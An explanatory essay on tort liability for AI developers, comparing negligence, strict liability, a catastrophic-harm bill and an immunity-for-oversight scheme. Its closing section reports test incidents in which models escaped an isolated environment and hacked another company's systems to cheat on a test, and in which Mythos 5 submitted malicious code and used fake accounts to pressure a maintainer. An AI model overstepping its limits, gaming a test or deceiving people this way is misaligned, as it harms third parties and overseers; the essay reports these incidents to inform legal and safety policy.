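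Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, prefers negligence to a general rule of strict liability for misuse. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the stolen money. Yet the same lessons might help thousands of honest users, and the developer would collect only part of that benefit in fees. If it had to pay for the harm done by every dishonest user, it might stop offering the lessons.

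Strict liability does have an advantage over negligence. Shavell points out that an injurer who takes proper care under a negligence rule does not pay for the harm that remains, so he may carry on the activity too much. The law professor Gabriel Weil applies this to AI, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may be impossible to predict or prevent, so a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that a court could find the release itself careless if the remaining risk was too high. He doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer who said it had released a dangerous model because it didn't know how to make it safe.

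He also argues that strict liability works badly when a harm would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion can choose among three levels of protection for a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The table adds what the developer stands to lose under strict liability, which is never more than its $5 billion.

| Protection | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost |
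|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Comprehensive protection costs $190 million more than basic protection and prevents another $1.8 billion of expected harm. But the developer's own costs are lowest with basic protection, so it would choose basic protection under strict liability.

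Negligence improves on this, because a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. If courts required advanced protection, the developer would spend $50 million on it and avoid liability, because basic protection would cost $60 million in total. If courts required comprehensive protection, the developer would still save money by choosing basic protection and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would encourage developers to adopt even comprehensive protection, but on these figures it would not be enough. He accepts that no form of liability gives developers enough incentive to prevent harms this large.

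A developer already facing a ruinous lawsuit might even become more reckless. It could rush out a risky product in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it would have little left to lose if that product also caused harm.

### Why a developer might prefer not to look

Liability can also discourage developers from finding out what their models can do. Suppose a developer considers testing whether its chatbot helps beginners attack hospitals. If the test shows that it does, the developer can fix the problem. But after an attack, the hospital's lawyers could use the result to argue that the chatbot was capable of causing the damage and that the developer knew. The court might then award punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the developer. The lawyers would have less evidence if nobody had run the test.

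Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling because the public depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. The same incentive can affect how they release a model. A company that hosts a model may have logs showing that an attacker used it. If the company publishes the weights instead, victims may never prove which model was involved, so the more dangerous kind of release could reduce the developer's legal risk. Under negligence, a jury might count that choice against the company, but strict liability has no similar way to offset the incentive.

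Testing can help a developer's defence too, since it is evidence of care, and a court may consider it careless not to test. Companies also have reasons besides lawsuits to avoid bad news, such as the risk of losing customers, so it is hard to know how much liability adds to the problem. California's requirement to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents should reduce the problem somewhat, although a company that follows the law can still decide how hard to look for risks.

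To change the incentive, Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to investigate the harm or hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having hired them. He doubts these changes would be enough, and wants outsiders to have legal power to check developers' precautions before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that they are emerging.

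### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has drafted a bill that takes the opposite view of strict liability. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers it to legislators as model legislation. It would apply when a frontier model causes any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

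- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injuries to at least 500 people;
- at least $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or the model defective. The institute argues that they rarely could, because the company holds the evidence about training and safety decisions. It compares frontier AI to storing explosives, for which the law often imposes strict liability. All frontier developers involved in making a model would be jointly and severally liable. Deployers, universities and users would be exempt from the new liability, and a developer could not shift its costs to them by contract. People could still sue for negligence under existing law.

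The high thresholds answer part of Ramakrishnan's objection, since a developer would owe nothing under the bill for one stolen crypto wallet. But if the beginner in his example went on to disable a power grid, a court would have to decide whether the programming lessons had caused the disruption. The bill also does little about bankruptcy, since a developer that can't pay for 100,000 deaths has no more to lose from 200,000. Shavell lists one possible response, which is to require anyone who engages in a dangerous activity to have a minimum amount of assets, but the institute's summary of the bill doesn't mention such a requirement or compulsory insurance.

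Its rule on open-weight models is the most demanding. For five years after releasing the weights, a developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from anything others built with them. The developer could not withdraw the copies or monitor their use. Supporters can reply that a company should consider this before it releases the weights. The rule would probably discourage American companies from publishing capable models, but Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and American victims could find it much harder to collect damages from them.

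### Immunity in return for oversight

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers could choose to accept oversight from a private body, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, victims could not sue them in tort over customers' misuse of their models. The government would license and supervise several of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball wrote the paper while he was a fellow at Fathom, the group that promotes independent verifiers.

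He doesn't oppose punishing misuse, but he thinks even well-designed rules on use are not enough for frontier AI. Only the developer can take primary responsibility for precautions such as making a model resistant to jailbreaks or watching for illicit requests. He also thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Under his scheme, developers would have a reason to accept checks before any harm occurred. It might even make companies less reluctant to look for ways their models could be misused, because a test that revealed one would no longer help a victim win damages.

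The immunity can leave most victims uncompensated. Suppose a customer with $100,000 uses a certified model to cause $500 million of damage. The victims can sue him for what he has, but they cannot sue the developer, the only party with enough money to compensate more than a tiny fraction of them. The scheme would still be worthwhile if the oversight prevented enough disasters, but fear of a lawsuit would no longer encourage the developer to fix weaknesses that the private body overlooked.

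As with the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, lenient bodies might attract more business. Ball's proposal includes measures meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the bodies. But that oversight requires skilled officials, and the proposal was partly meant to avoid relying on the government's ability to keep up.

Developers would join only if the immunity outweighed the burden of oversight for them. Ramakrishnan says it is unclear how far developers are liable for misuse even under ordinary negligence. If courts rarely held them responsible, immunity would be worth little and careless developers would have no reason to join. A strict liability law like the Future of Life Institute's would make immunity far more attractive. But a legislature that adopted both would have to decide whether a certified developer was immune after a catastrophe.

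Open-weight models pose a further difficulty. Ball acknowledges that their developers often cannot monitor use or guarantee that safeguards will remain in place, and he does not claim to have solved this problem. A private body could certify how carefully a developer had tested such a model before release. But if it also granted the developer immunity for whatever people later did with the model, the developer would have little financial reason to worry about risks it could no longer control.

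### When nobody intended the harm

All these arrangements assume that somebody misused the model, but in some recent incidents nobody did. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that no human directed the intrusion.

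The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered something similar a week later, during its own tests of hacking ability. In an October account, AISI (2026) describes models taking unauthorised actions against real people unconnected to the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

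Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it was trying to complete its assigned task. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off some of the developer's filters, so the incident does not show how often models would do this in ordinary use. Unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of 122 test runs. Of the seven models tested, only Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19.

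Suppose the code had got through and damaged thousands of computers. Prosecutors could have charged a person who did that. But many offences require knowledge or intent, and the testers expected the model to attack a simulated network. Anthropic had trained the model but was not running the test. A court can't convict the model, because it is not a legal person. So a ban on hacking could have been in force without anybody being guilty of breaking it.

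A court could not easily solve this by treating the model's reasoning as the company's state of mind. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The defence could cite the reasoning as evidence of an honest mistake, even if a prosecutor cited the answers as evidence of knowledge.

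Offences based on recklessness would cover more cases, but only those in which somebody had seen the risk. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this kind and severity. Anyone who runs similar tests now will find that harder to say, because the July incidents were widely reported. But if an ordinary business owner asks an agent to find a supplier's prices and it breaks into the supplier's database, she may have had no idea that this could happen.

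Civil law can compensate victims without finding a guilty mind, but it too has gaps. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters somebody's database without damaging it. The owner has to spend a lot of money investigating, and tort law currently offers no remedy. He suggests courts borrow from the hacking statutes to define what a careful developer must prevent its models from doing. If a model did something that would be a serious crime for a human, a jury could find the developer careless without further proof, though the developer could still try to show it had taken reasonable care.

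Legislators could make it easier to hold developers liable for harm their models cause. The Future of Life Institute's bill would stop a developer from defending itself by saying that a model "acted on its own", but only after a catastrophe. The SAFE AI draft in Congress would make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties without requiring a catastrophe. Either would give victims somebody to sue, but a large enough disaster would still cost more than a developer could pay.

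In AISI's case, precautions limited the damage. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff then contained the incident within about an hour. The institute has since decided to restrict internet access more tightly during its hacking tests and to monitor them as they run. A law could require similar precautions from anyone who lets a powerful agent act on the open internet, and an inspector could check them without establishing what any person or model intended.
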